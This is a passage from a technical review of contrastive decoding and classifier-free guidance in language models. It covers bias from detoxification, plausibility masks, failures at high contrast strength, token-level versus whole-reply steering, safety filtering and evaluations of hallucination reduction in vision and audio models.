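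Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they detoxified mainly by filtering its training data. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Afterwards it predicted both less well, especially those about women. Among ethnic groups, its predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. They again worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for white-aligned tweets.

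They also found that automatic scores become less trustworthy as detoxification gets stronger. Human raters read continuations that Perspective API had scored above 0.75 and judged most of those from strongly detoxified models to be non-toxic. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could therefore remove the word rather than actual abuse.

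The classifier's scores also differed from the raters' on dialect. When the filtered model generated 25 continuations per prompt, Perspective API classified at least one as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of white-aligned prompts. Raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, which showed no clear difference between the dialects, although each average came from only 100 continuations. Morabito and colleagues add that updates to Perspective API change the scores it gives the same text, so results from different years aren't strictly comparable.

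Later classifiers have the same fault. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, rated African-American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average and scored it 8.8 times as high for identity hate. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African-American language in reward models, which developers use to train chat models on human preferences. The problem could therefore also affect models that nobody has steered during decoding.

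Welbl and colleagues thought that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) describes a method meant to remove toxicity and racial bias together by adjusting GPT-2 Large while it generates text. On 2,019 pairs of prompts in the two dialects, the method lowered toxicity for both and produced more fluent text than the original model, while DExperts made the text much less fluent. Fluency was measured by perplexity, however, and a continuation that switches from African-American English to standard English can score well on that measure without serving the person who wrote the prompt.

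## Contrast strength, the plausibility mask and the breakdown of text

With any method in the family, a high enough α produces wrong answers, stray characters or nonsense. A single very unlikely token can start the breakdown.

### How a junk token wins

We can add a fourth token to the lease example, a meaningless fragment that the model almost never writes. It has a probability of 0.001 with the instruction and 0.000001 under the default prompt, and the probability of "The" with the instruction falls by 0.001 to compensate.

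| Token | With the instruction | Default prompt | Ratio | Steered, α = 0.5 | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.300 | 0.05 | 6 | 54% | 54% | 1% |
| Sure | 0.600 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 38% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| The | 0.099 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Fragment | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 99% |

At α = 1, the fragment scores 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, more than twice the score of "Sure". At α = 2, it scores 1,000, while "Sorry" scores 10.8. A greedy decoder would switch from "Sorry" to the fragment at about α = 1.1. A decoder that samples could pick the fragment at a lower α, since the fragment already has a 2% chance at α = 0.5.

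The large ratio doesn't mean that the fragment suits the instruction. A model's probability estimates are least reliable for very unlikely tokens like this one, because training hardly penalises the model for giving a useless token one chance in a million instead of one in a billion. The ratio between two such estimates can be enormous by accident, and this only has to happen for one of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

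In Li and colleagues' example about Honolulu and Hawaii, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. That ratio of about 37,500 was higher than the ratio for the correct answer, "1961", so a rule that scores tokens by the ratio alone would choose "NetMessage". Including the base probability only delays the problem until α is larger. "NetMessage" would score about 0.0001 at α = 1 but about 4 at α = 2, while a token with the same probability under both models can never score above 1.

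### The plausibility mask

Li and colleagues' solution was to remove unlikely tokens before applying the contrast. The plausibility mask keeps a token only if

positive probability of the token ≥ τ × positive probability of the leading token

They set τ = 0.1 in all their main experiments. In the lease example, "Sure" has the highest probability, 0.60, so the cutoff is 0.06. The fragment falls far below the cutoff, and the other three tokens pass. "Sorry" then has a probability of 78% at α = 1 and 97% at α = 2, almost the same as before the fragment was added.

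The cutoff adapts to the model's confidence. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, no other token can pass. If its probability is only 0.05, the cutoff is 0.005 and dozens of tokens may pass.

The mask also protects easy choices. After "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the ratio of the two probabilities is almost exactly 1. Without the mask, the 2022 rule, which has no base term, would rank "orn" below many bad continuations. The mask removes every token except "orn".

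When Li and colleagues removed the mask, GPT-2 XL's text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, and its perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000. The text still got a perfect diversity score, because that score measures only how rarely phrases repeat.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) added the mask to CFG. The paper notes that this departs from the Bayesian interpretation, in which a token could score highly purely because it is evidence of the prompt, but reports that it works well in practice. O'Brien and Lewis found their results fairly insensitive to τ as long as α stayed below 1, so the exact threshold seems to matter little at moderate strengths. A high threshold changes the text even without a contrast, since a stricter mask brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, as *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding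 in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) confirmed.

### What the mask rules out

The mask can also remove the token the developer wants. Suppose the instruction raises "Sorry" from 0.001 to 0.05, while "Sure" stays at 0.85. Without a mask, the contrast at α = 1 would raise "Sorry" to 0.73. With τ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.085, so the decoder can't choose "Sorry" at any α.

The plausibility mask lets the contrast promote a token only if its probability under the positive distribution is at least τ times that of the most likely token. At τ = 0.1, the token can trail by at most 2.3 logits. Two of the three cases of stubborn knowledge that Bi and colleagues measured had smaller gaps. In the third, "Australia" trailed "Europe" by 4.64 logits, or about 100 to 1, so this mask would exclude it even though α = 0.51 would otherwise be enough to promote it.

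The same limit can prevent over-amplification. In the earlier role-prompt example, the contrast raised the chance of refusing a legitimate question from 5% to 73%. If a single opening word held most of the remaining 95%, a mask at τ = 0.1 would have removed the refusal. The mask depends only on probability, so it can also remove refusals that are wanted.

Lowering τ admits more wanted tokens and more junk. At τ = 0.005, "Australia" would pass but the junk fragment in the lease example would not. At τ = 0.001, both would pass. A developer can also try a clearer or more forceful instruction. The cutoff uses the positive distribution, so this may lift the wanted token above the cutoff before any contrast is applied.

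### Results at increasing strength

Sanchez and colleagues tested CFG on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The table shows the results for CodeGen-350M, a small model from 2022, at temperature 0.2. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes its tests.

| α | γ | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 10 attempts | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
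| 0 | 1.0 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 10.3% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

With a single attempt, the best result came at α = 0.1, where the gain was little more than one problem. With 100 attempts, the number of problems solved fell with every increase in α, from about 36 to 29. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it. Guidance made the attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

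They measured this narrowing on Falcon-7B, using about 33,000 prompts. Guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, from 5.4 to 4.7. Unlike a lower temperature, guidance also changed the ranking of tokens. Only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability were the same as without guidance.

Sanchez and colleagues had WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B write out their reasoning on arithmetic word problems. Guidance made the solutions more likely to end with an answer in a valid format. Accuracy also rose at low strengths, but at high strengths it fell while the format stayed valid, so checking only the format would have missed the decline.

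O'Brien and Lewis tested contrastive decoding on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with LLaMA models of four sizes. The negative model had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Positive model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
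| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

All of these runs used a mask with τ = 0.1, so very unlikely tokens can't explain the losses at α = 1. The largest model peaked at the lowest strength and was the only one that ended up doing worse than it did without the contrast. O'Brien and Lewis observe that a strong contrast does more harm when the two models differ more in ability. Larger differences between the logits have much the same effect as a larger α, so a value that works for one pair of models may be too strong for another.

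The best strength also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, the 65-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.2% without the contrast to 87.4% at α = 0.5 and 88.0% at α = 1. On easy science questions, its score had already fallen from 79.1% to 76.9% by α = 1. The losses Dong and colleagues found on checkable instructions at α = 2 follow the same pattern of gains and then decline.

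Models that don't write from left to right can also break down. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) tested guidance on diffusion language models, using a weaker version of each model as the negative. Models that applied the guidance to logits failed at scales of 10 and above, while one that applied it to continuous vectors remained stable up to a scale of 100.

### Penalising correct tokens

Even with a mask and a moderate α, the contrast can lower a correct token's score because the negative distribution also favours that token. This can happen in a looped language model, which passes each token through the same layers many times and can produce logits after each pass. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) uses an early pass as the negative distribution and the last pass as the positive one. For Huginn-0125, which makes 32 passes, it usually uses the eighth as the negative. Its strength setting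 of 0.3 is equivalent to α = 0.43 under greedy decoding, and it uses a mask with τ = 0.1.

In one problem, Huginn correctly wrote 43 × 3 = 129 without the contrast but wrote 1,293 with it. At the position after the "1", both passes ranked "2" first, but the early pass gave it a slightly higher probability. The contrast lowered the score of "2" and put a comma ahead of it. The comma must have had at least a tenth of the probability of "2", or the mask would have removed it.

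Small changes are enough to cause such an error. Suppose the last pass gave "2" a probability of 0.50 and the comma 0.40, while the early pass gave them 0.55 and 0.20. At α = 0.43, "2" would score 0.48 and the comma 0.54. The comma would overtake "2" because its probability rose between the two passes, even though "2" was still more likely in the last one.

Yu and colleagues measured how often the contrast changed the top choice across 58,447 tokens on GSM8K. They classed a token as hard if the model's lead for its final choice had shrunk by more than 1.5 logits from its peak in an earlier pass, and as easy otherwise. The contrast changed 0.82% of easy tokens and 8.78% of hard ones. But easy tokens were far more common, so they accounted for nearly half of the changes, about 430 compared with 550 for hard tokens. The mask would block some of these changes, and not all of them are errors.

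Changing one token can alter the whole solution. In another problem, the contrast replaced the opening word "The" with "4", which led the model to a different line of reasoning and a wrong answer. The contrast changed the first token in about 1.2% of solutions.

Average accuracy can rise even when the contrast introduces many new errors. Overall, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, from 33.2% to 36.4%, and the contrast corrected 1.49 wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. If that ratio applies to the same runs, the contrast corrected about 10% of all answers and made about 6% wrong, or roughly one in five of the answers that had been right.

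O'Brien and Lewis saw similar side effects with two separate models. In 100 GSM8K solutions at α = 0.5, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but larger tests also showed slight losses on skills that small models partly share. The 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.6% on plain multiplication and subtraction, and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

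### Steering only at uncertain tokens

If most tokens need no correction, a decoder could apply the contrast only where the model is uncertain. Yu and colleagues tested this by limiting the contrast to one type of token at a time.

| Where the contrast applied | Share of tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 33.2% |
| Hard tokens only | 10.7% | 35.7% |
| Easy tokens only | 89.0% | 34.7% |
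| All tokens | 100% | 36.4% |

Steering only the hard tokens, a tenth of the total, kept almost four fifths of the gain. Steering the easy tokens also helped on balance, and steering every token worked best, so some useful corrections evidently fell outside the definition of a hard token.

Other methods measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution. *Less is More* (2025) introduces minimal test-time intervention (MTI), which applies CFG only when entropy exceeds a threshold. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a similar rule for models that answer questions about sound.

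Yu and colleagues compared MTI with their own method, LoopCD, on two looped models. For MTI, they used the negative prompt "OUTPUT ERROR" and α = 0.5. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without steering, with MTI and with LoopCD.

| Test | Huginn-0125 | Ouro-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2 / 33.5 / 36.6 | 78.7 / 76.9 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500, any equivalent answer | 13.6 / 15.2 / 15.6 | 50.2 / 54.2 / 51.4 |
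| MATH-500, required format | 12.2 / 13.4 / 15.2 | 34.6 / 22.6 / 37.4 |
| HumanEval | 24.4 / 25.0 / 30.5 | 69.5 / 70.7 / 74.4 |

MTI mostly gave smaller gains than LoopCD. With MTI, Ouro solved more MATH-500 problems than with either alternative, but far fewer of its answers were in the required format, so limiting the contrast to uncertain tokens didn't prevent side effects. The two methods also use different negatives, so comparing them tests selective steering less directly than the comparison between hard and easy tokens does.

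A decoder can also vary the strength gradually instead of switching the contrast on and off. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) sets it from the gap between the two most likely tokens:

α = α_max × [1 − (highest probability − second-highest probability)]

In the lease example, the two highest probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, so α is 70% of its maximum. If the model gives one token 0.99 and the next 0.005, α falls to 1.5% of its maximum. The lower α protects easy choices such as "orn" after "unic".

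The mask is still needed when the contrast strength varies. With a maximum strength of 2, the formula gives α = 1.4 in the lease example, and without a mask the junk fragment would still be the most likely token, with a probability of 79%. The formula gives a high strength because the model is uncertain at that position, even though the risk comes from a token in the tail.

All of these rules rely on the assumption that a confident model is usually right. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but not when a developer wants to override a habit. A model may be very confident when it ignores an instruction, and the rule would then switch off the contrast where the developer needs it most. If "Australia" and "Europe" were the only two candidates, for example, the formula would set α to about 2% of its maximum, so the maximum would have to be about 27 for α to reach the required 0.51.

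### Steering tokens and steering whole replies

Steering one token at a time only approximates steering whole replies, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a system prompt tells the assistant to decline legal advice, and the reply can begin with "I" or "Here". Each opening has a probability of 0.5 with or without the prompt. After "I", the prompt raises the probability of "can't" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers "can" from 0.9 to 0.1. After "Here", the assistant gives the advice either way.

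At α = 1 (γ = 2), the contrast leaves the first token alone, because both ratios are 1. The decoder therefore picks "Here" half the time, and the reply gives legal advice. Applying the same formula to whole replies gives a different result:

| Reply | With the prompt | Without it | Steering each token | Steering whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't …" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 49.9% | 88.9% |
| "I can …" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
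| "Here …" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 11.0% |

The whole-reply score for "I can't" is 0.45 × (0.45 / 0.05) = 4.05, while "Here" scores 0.50, so replies that begin with "I" get 89% of the total. Raising α widens the gap between the two approaches. The whole-reply formula gives "I" 55% at α = 0.1 and 99% at α = 2, while steering each token leaves it at 50% at every α.

The difference comes from the normaliser, the sum by which the decoder divides the scores at each step. After "I", the scores are 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for "can't" and about 0.01 for "can", so the normaliser is 8.11. After "Here", where the prompt changes nothing, it is 1. Dividing by 8.11 removes the advantage that "I" had gained by leading to a refusal. In general, the probability that token steering gives to a text is

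whole-text score / (normaliser at step 1 × normaliser at step 2 × …)

Token steering matches the whole-text formula only if the product of the normalisers is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the equivalent result for temperature and notes that the condition almost always fails because each normaliser depends on the text so far. Sanchez and colleagues omit these normalisers when they derive CFG, and treat the two distributions as proportional. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Progress by Pieces*, do the same for models that generate images token by token, although they acknowledge that the corresponding claim about diffusion models is generally incorrect.

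### Sampling whole replies more accurately

Most recent work on this problem concerns power sampling, which raises a text's probability to a power and so favours texts that were already likely. Power sampling is a special case of the contrast in which the negative distribution gives every token the same probability. The contrast at strength α then raises the positive probabilities to the power 1 + α, which for single tokens is the same as lowering the temperature.

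Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with two-letter texts, where the relative weights are 0.40 for "ab" and 0.25 each for "ba" and "bb". Squaring the weights of whole texts gives 0.16 to those that begin with "a" and 0.125 to those that begin with "b". A low temperature instead squares the total for each first letter, which gives 0.16 to "a" and 0.25 to "b". Low-temperature token sampling thus favours a first letter with several mediocre continuations over one with a single good continuation. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that no simple adjustment at each step can fix this, because the decoder needs information about what would follow each candidate token to match the whole-text distribution.

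Karan and Du solve this by revising the text as the model writes it. The sampler picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare under the whole-text formula. With enough revisions, the results follow the whole-text distribution. The method nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems and outperformed them on programming. In bad cases, the number of revisions needed can grow exponentially.

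*Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several partial texts in parallel. After each token, the sampler adjusts the weight of each text to correct for the step-by-step normalisation. Occasionally it copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the legal-advice example, about five of ten partial replies would begin with "I" and five with "Here". If the sampler proposes tokens with ordinary token steering, the correction at each step is the normaliser, so the next token multiplies the weights of the "I" replies by 8.11 and leaves the others unchanged. The "I" replies then hold 89% of the weight, as the whole-reply formula requires. But with CFG, ten replies would need 20 passes through the model per token instead of two.

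Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how much it can matter whether prompts are combined token by token or over whole completions. They multiplied GPT-2's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token favoured completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, whereas multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both a physicist and an author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token ones.

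Chan and colleagues also ran their sampler with ten partial texts on larger models. Combining two prompts usually beat using the better prompt alone on database queries, maths, word sorting and structured documents, but not on multiple-choice questions. When they combined prompts by multiplication, accuracy was mostly higher when the sampler approximated the whole-text distribution more closely. They didn't test combinations that divide one distribution by another, as a contrast does.

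Division could make the correction riskier. In the lease example at α = 2, the junk fragment raises the normaliser from about 11 to more than 1,000. Without a mask, a sampler that weights partial texts by their normalisers would keep copying those that had reached such a token, because sampling the contrast formula more accurately also reproduces its errors.

Evidence that these samplers help is mixed. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that both kinds fail to sample the whole-text distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computing. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines why power sampling can make answers worse. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combined the predictions from several lines of reasoning and compared token-by-token sampling with a whole-answer correction. The correction mostly changed the wording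 of answers, not how well the model did the task, so the paper kept token-by-token sampling, which needs less computing.

The approximation is probably adequate for weak steering. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, studied a method that adds vectors to a model's internal state just before it computes the logits. They wanted to limit how far this moved the distribution of whole replies. The total effect is hard to calculate because changing one token also changes the text that all later tokens continue. They proved that the maximum error from what their method leaves out shrinks with the square of the steering's size, so halving the steering cuts it to a quarter. The proof doesn't guarantee a small error for strong steering.

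### Filtering by the expected outcome

Value-filtered decoding intervenes only when a reply is likely to turn out badly. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to estimate, from the text so far, the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The decoder removes every candidate token whose estimate is below a threshold c and samples from the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. In the legal-advice example, a similar classifier trained to predict refusals could remove "Here" at the first step, which contrastive decoding could not do at any contrast strength.

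The method also limits how often it disturbs replies that would have been safe anyway. If the classifier were perfect, a reply whose estimate had fallen below c would have less than a c chance of ending safely, so few safe replies would ever cross the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe replies affected is at most

c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the model's probability of answering a given prompt safely, and the average is over prompts that received safe replies. If p is 0.95 for every prompt, the limit is about 5% at c = 0.5 and 21% at c = 0.8. Real classifiers make mistakes that can break this guarantee, so Einbinder and colleagues also describe a way to choose c using a separate set of safe replies.

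They compare their filter with methods that multiply each token's probability by e^(λ × estimate), where λ sets the strength. With λ = 10, an error of 0.1 in the estimates can shift as much as 46% of the probability to the wrong tokens. A filter goes wrong only when an error pushes an estimate across the threshold c, so it is more reliable when few estimates lie close to c. Contrastive decoding also puts its evidence in an exponent, so at α = 2, an error of 2 in the log of a token's ratio multiplies the token's odds by about 55.

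In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, the filter balanced safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model better than the other methods they tested. But it needs a trained classifier for each behaviour, whereas CFG needs only a second prompt. It also needs at least one acceptable token at every step, and a high threshold may leave none.

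## Whether the contrast carries the intended signal

A contrast amplifies every difference between two distributions, so a better score doesn't show that the intended difference caused the improvement. In PREADD's pronoun test, for example, average bias fell because the contrast favoured female pronouns in most occupations, not because it removed stereotypes. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error called hallucination, which is easy to check for.

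Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses the model's predictions from the original image as the positive distribution and its predictions from a noisy copy as the negative one. With the noisy copy, the predictions should depend more on which objects usually appear together, and subtracting the negative distribution is meant to remove that influence.

### A push towards "yes"

The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) uses POPE to test VCD and self-introspective decoding (SID). SID's negative pass keeps only the parts of the image that the model attends to least. The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, in per cent.

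| Questions | No contrast | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images, random objects | 87.1 / 39.2 | 88.6 / 46.4 | 87.9 / 42.3 |
| GQA images, adversarial objects | 80.9 / 54.0 | 78.0 / 63.3 | 79.9 / 57.8 |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets of questions. This raised accuracy on the first set, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the second, where it had answered "yes" too often. The noisy image mostly made the model answer "no" instead of encouraging hallucinations, and subtracting a distribution that favours "no" makes "yes" more likely.

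Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods that can't detect a hallucination. The first added the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the random COCO questions, VCD raised the accuracy of three models by 1.5, 2.5 and 1.8 percentage points. The first sham method raised it by 0.5, 3.5 and 1.4 points, and the second by 2.5, 3.3 and 2.3.

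The plausibility mask is a second source of misleading gains. Many papers compared contrastive methods with ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks the less likely answer. In one example, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would wrongly answer "yes" about one time in eleven. A mask with τ = 0.1 sets the cutoff at 9.1%, which removes "yes" and makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding.

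On GQA questions, the mask alone raised the accuracy of sampled answers by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and VCD, which includes the mask, raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The mask accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain on average in Yin and colleagues' table, though they conclude that it explains nearly all of it. VCD scored slightly higher than the mask alone in all nine comparisons. The comparison with greedy decoding is more important. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.4% with VCD and sampling, and 80.9% with plain greedy decoding.

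### One constant for every question

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each method moved the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" when LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 9,000 POPE questions. It also tested instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which adds a misleading instruction to the negative input.

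The model had answered "yes" correctly to 3,453 questions and wrongly to about 260. A method that targets hallucinations should push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method pushes a randomly chosen wrong "yes" further towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Positive shifts favour "yes".

| Method | AUC | Average shift, wrong "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Accuracy on all questions |
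|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | – | 0 | 0 | 85.49% |
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.04% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.04% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.89% |
| Best single constant | 0.5 | +0.84 | +0.84 | 86.86% |

VCD barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". SID has the highest AUC only because it pushed correct answers towards "yes" even more strongly than wrong ones. ICD did push wrong answers towards "no", but by an average of 0.17 logits, when "yes" typically led by about 3 logits.

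Adding the same number to the gap for every question, regardless of the image, beats all three methods (last row). Bendre and colleagues found the best constant by trying many values on the same questions, which inflates its accuracy. In another comparison, which needed no such search, they replaced VCD's individual shifts with their average, and accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%. The same replacement raised SID's accuracy by about half a point and lowered ICD's by 0.11 points. Any information about a particular image would have to be in how the shift varies between questions, and that variation lowered accuracy for VCD and SID.

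The test was sensitive enough to find a useful signal, since a shift that Bendre and colleagues built to suppress wrong answers had an AUC of about 0.89. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state, and these could often detect whether the object was present, even in the negative pass. Subtracting one pass from the other largely cancels the information they share, which helps DExperts but here removes information that the method needs.

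### Captions and random noise

On a yes/no test, a general push towards one answer is easy to mistake for an improvement. Captioning doesn't have this weakness, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 images in detail. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one absent object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
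| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD with the mask | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with the mask | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest errors on all three models. The mask alone came close on two, but adding VCD's contrast to the mask made the results worse on all three. Yin and colleagues had seen the same harm in a similar test that used greedy decoding throughout, where VCD raised the percentage from 21.6 to 25.4.

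Bendre and colleagues then kept the mask but replaced VCD's changes to LLaVA's logits with random numbers of the same average and spread. The result was 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD (lower is better). With 500 images, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between noise, the mask alone and greedy decoding may be due to chance. But the comparison gives no evidence that VCD's contrast helped.

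They also looked at the ten highest-scoring candidates for each next token and picked out the object words. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the contrast either mostly raised the scores of both real and absent objects or mostly lowered both. SID on LLaVA was the one clear exception, raising the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowering those of 61% of the absent ones. It was also the only combination that produced fewer faulty captions than the mask alone.

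The measurements of individual yes/no shifts cover only LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, and the caption test recognises only 80 kinds of object. The results also cover only three ways of making a negative input. They show that these don't work as intended, but a negative input that keeps less of the relevant information might do better.

### Hesitation and faulty reasoning

Contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding in some audio tests. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice questions about recordings. In the two most effective methods, the negative input had either no recording or a noisy one, with α = 1 in both.

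Contrasting Qwen2.5-Omni's predictions with those it makes without the recording raised its average on SAKURA, a test of perception, from 69.6% to 82.7%. DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 gained only 1.1 and 2.6 points, and the method lowered both models' scores on MMAU, a test that requires more reasoning.

To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into four kinds. On Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about as often as they agreed with each other. The table shows how often the contrast corrected each kind of error by that model. The first column of figures averages the two methods, and the other two columns come from the method that leaves out the recording.

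| Error without the contrast | Corrected | Corrected when the first token changed | Corrected when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims there is no recording | 41.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Guesses or declines to answer | 34.2% | 43.3% | 22.5% |
| Gives faulty reasoning | 22.8% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Asserts a wrong answer without evidence | 19.1% | 24.6% | 14.1% |

Without a recording, the model tends to begin its reply with "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting those predictions makes these openings less likely, which helps when the original reply was hesitant. A reply with faulty reasoning usually begins with an ordinary word, and replacing that word doesn't fix the reasoning that follows.

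About two thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors were of the two hesitant kinds. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, 80.5% of errors involved faulty reasoning, and in Audio Flamingo 3, 99.5% were bare assertions. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend classifying a sample of a model's errors before deciding whether to use the method. With the method applied, the three models kept between 91% and 94% of the answers they had originally got right.

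Qwen2.5-Omni does improve, but much of the signal seems to concern hesitation rather than sound. A fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry" might have produced a similar gain, but Lin and colleagues didn't test one. Even guessing raises the score on a multiple-choice test, where a refusal always counts as wrong.

For text, Wang and colleagues credit contrastive decoding with preventing errors of abstract reasoning. The experiments behind this claim used a small model as the negative. Small models reason worse than large ones, so the subtraction is more likely to target faulty reasoning. Even so, O'Brien and Lewis found only slightly fewer misunderstandings in the maths solutions they checked.

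### When an average hides the harm

In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys tested guidance on LLaDA-Instruct, a diffusion language model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The tasks had requirements a program could check, such as including certain keywords or avoiding commas. In every task, guidance at α = 2 helped some prompts and harmed others.

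They also derived a condition for a small amount of guidance to help at a given step:

change in the chance of success ≈ α × covariance(logit difference, later chance of success)

The logit difference is a candidate's positive logit minus its negative logit. The later chance of success is the probability that the finished text meets the requirement if the model chooses that candidate and continues without steering. The covariance between these two quantities weights each candidate by its unsteered probability. It is positive if the contrast tends to favour candidates that lead to success, and zero if the two are unrelated. Adding the same amount to every candidate's logit difference doesn't change the covariance.

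The same formula works for ordinary next-token prediction. In the lease example, suppose that "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and the other two tokens never do. The covariance is then about 0.44, so α = 0.1 should raise the chance of a refusal by 4.4 percentage points, close to the exact increase of 4.6. If the user had asked an innocent question and success meant answering it, the same logit difference would have a covariance of −0.44. The usefulness of a contrast therefore depends on the prompt, not just on the contrast's size.

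Zhou and colleagues found that few steps had a positive effect, and most of those came early. When they turned guidance off at a suitable point for each prompt, the success rate on every task was no more than 3 points below that of full guidance, and sometimes higher. On most tasks, the typical stopping point came less than a third of the way through, when many blanks were still unfilled. The later guidance did harm on the sentiment task, where stopping early raised success from 66.6% to 70.8%.

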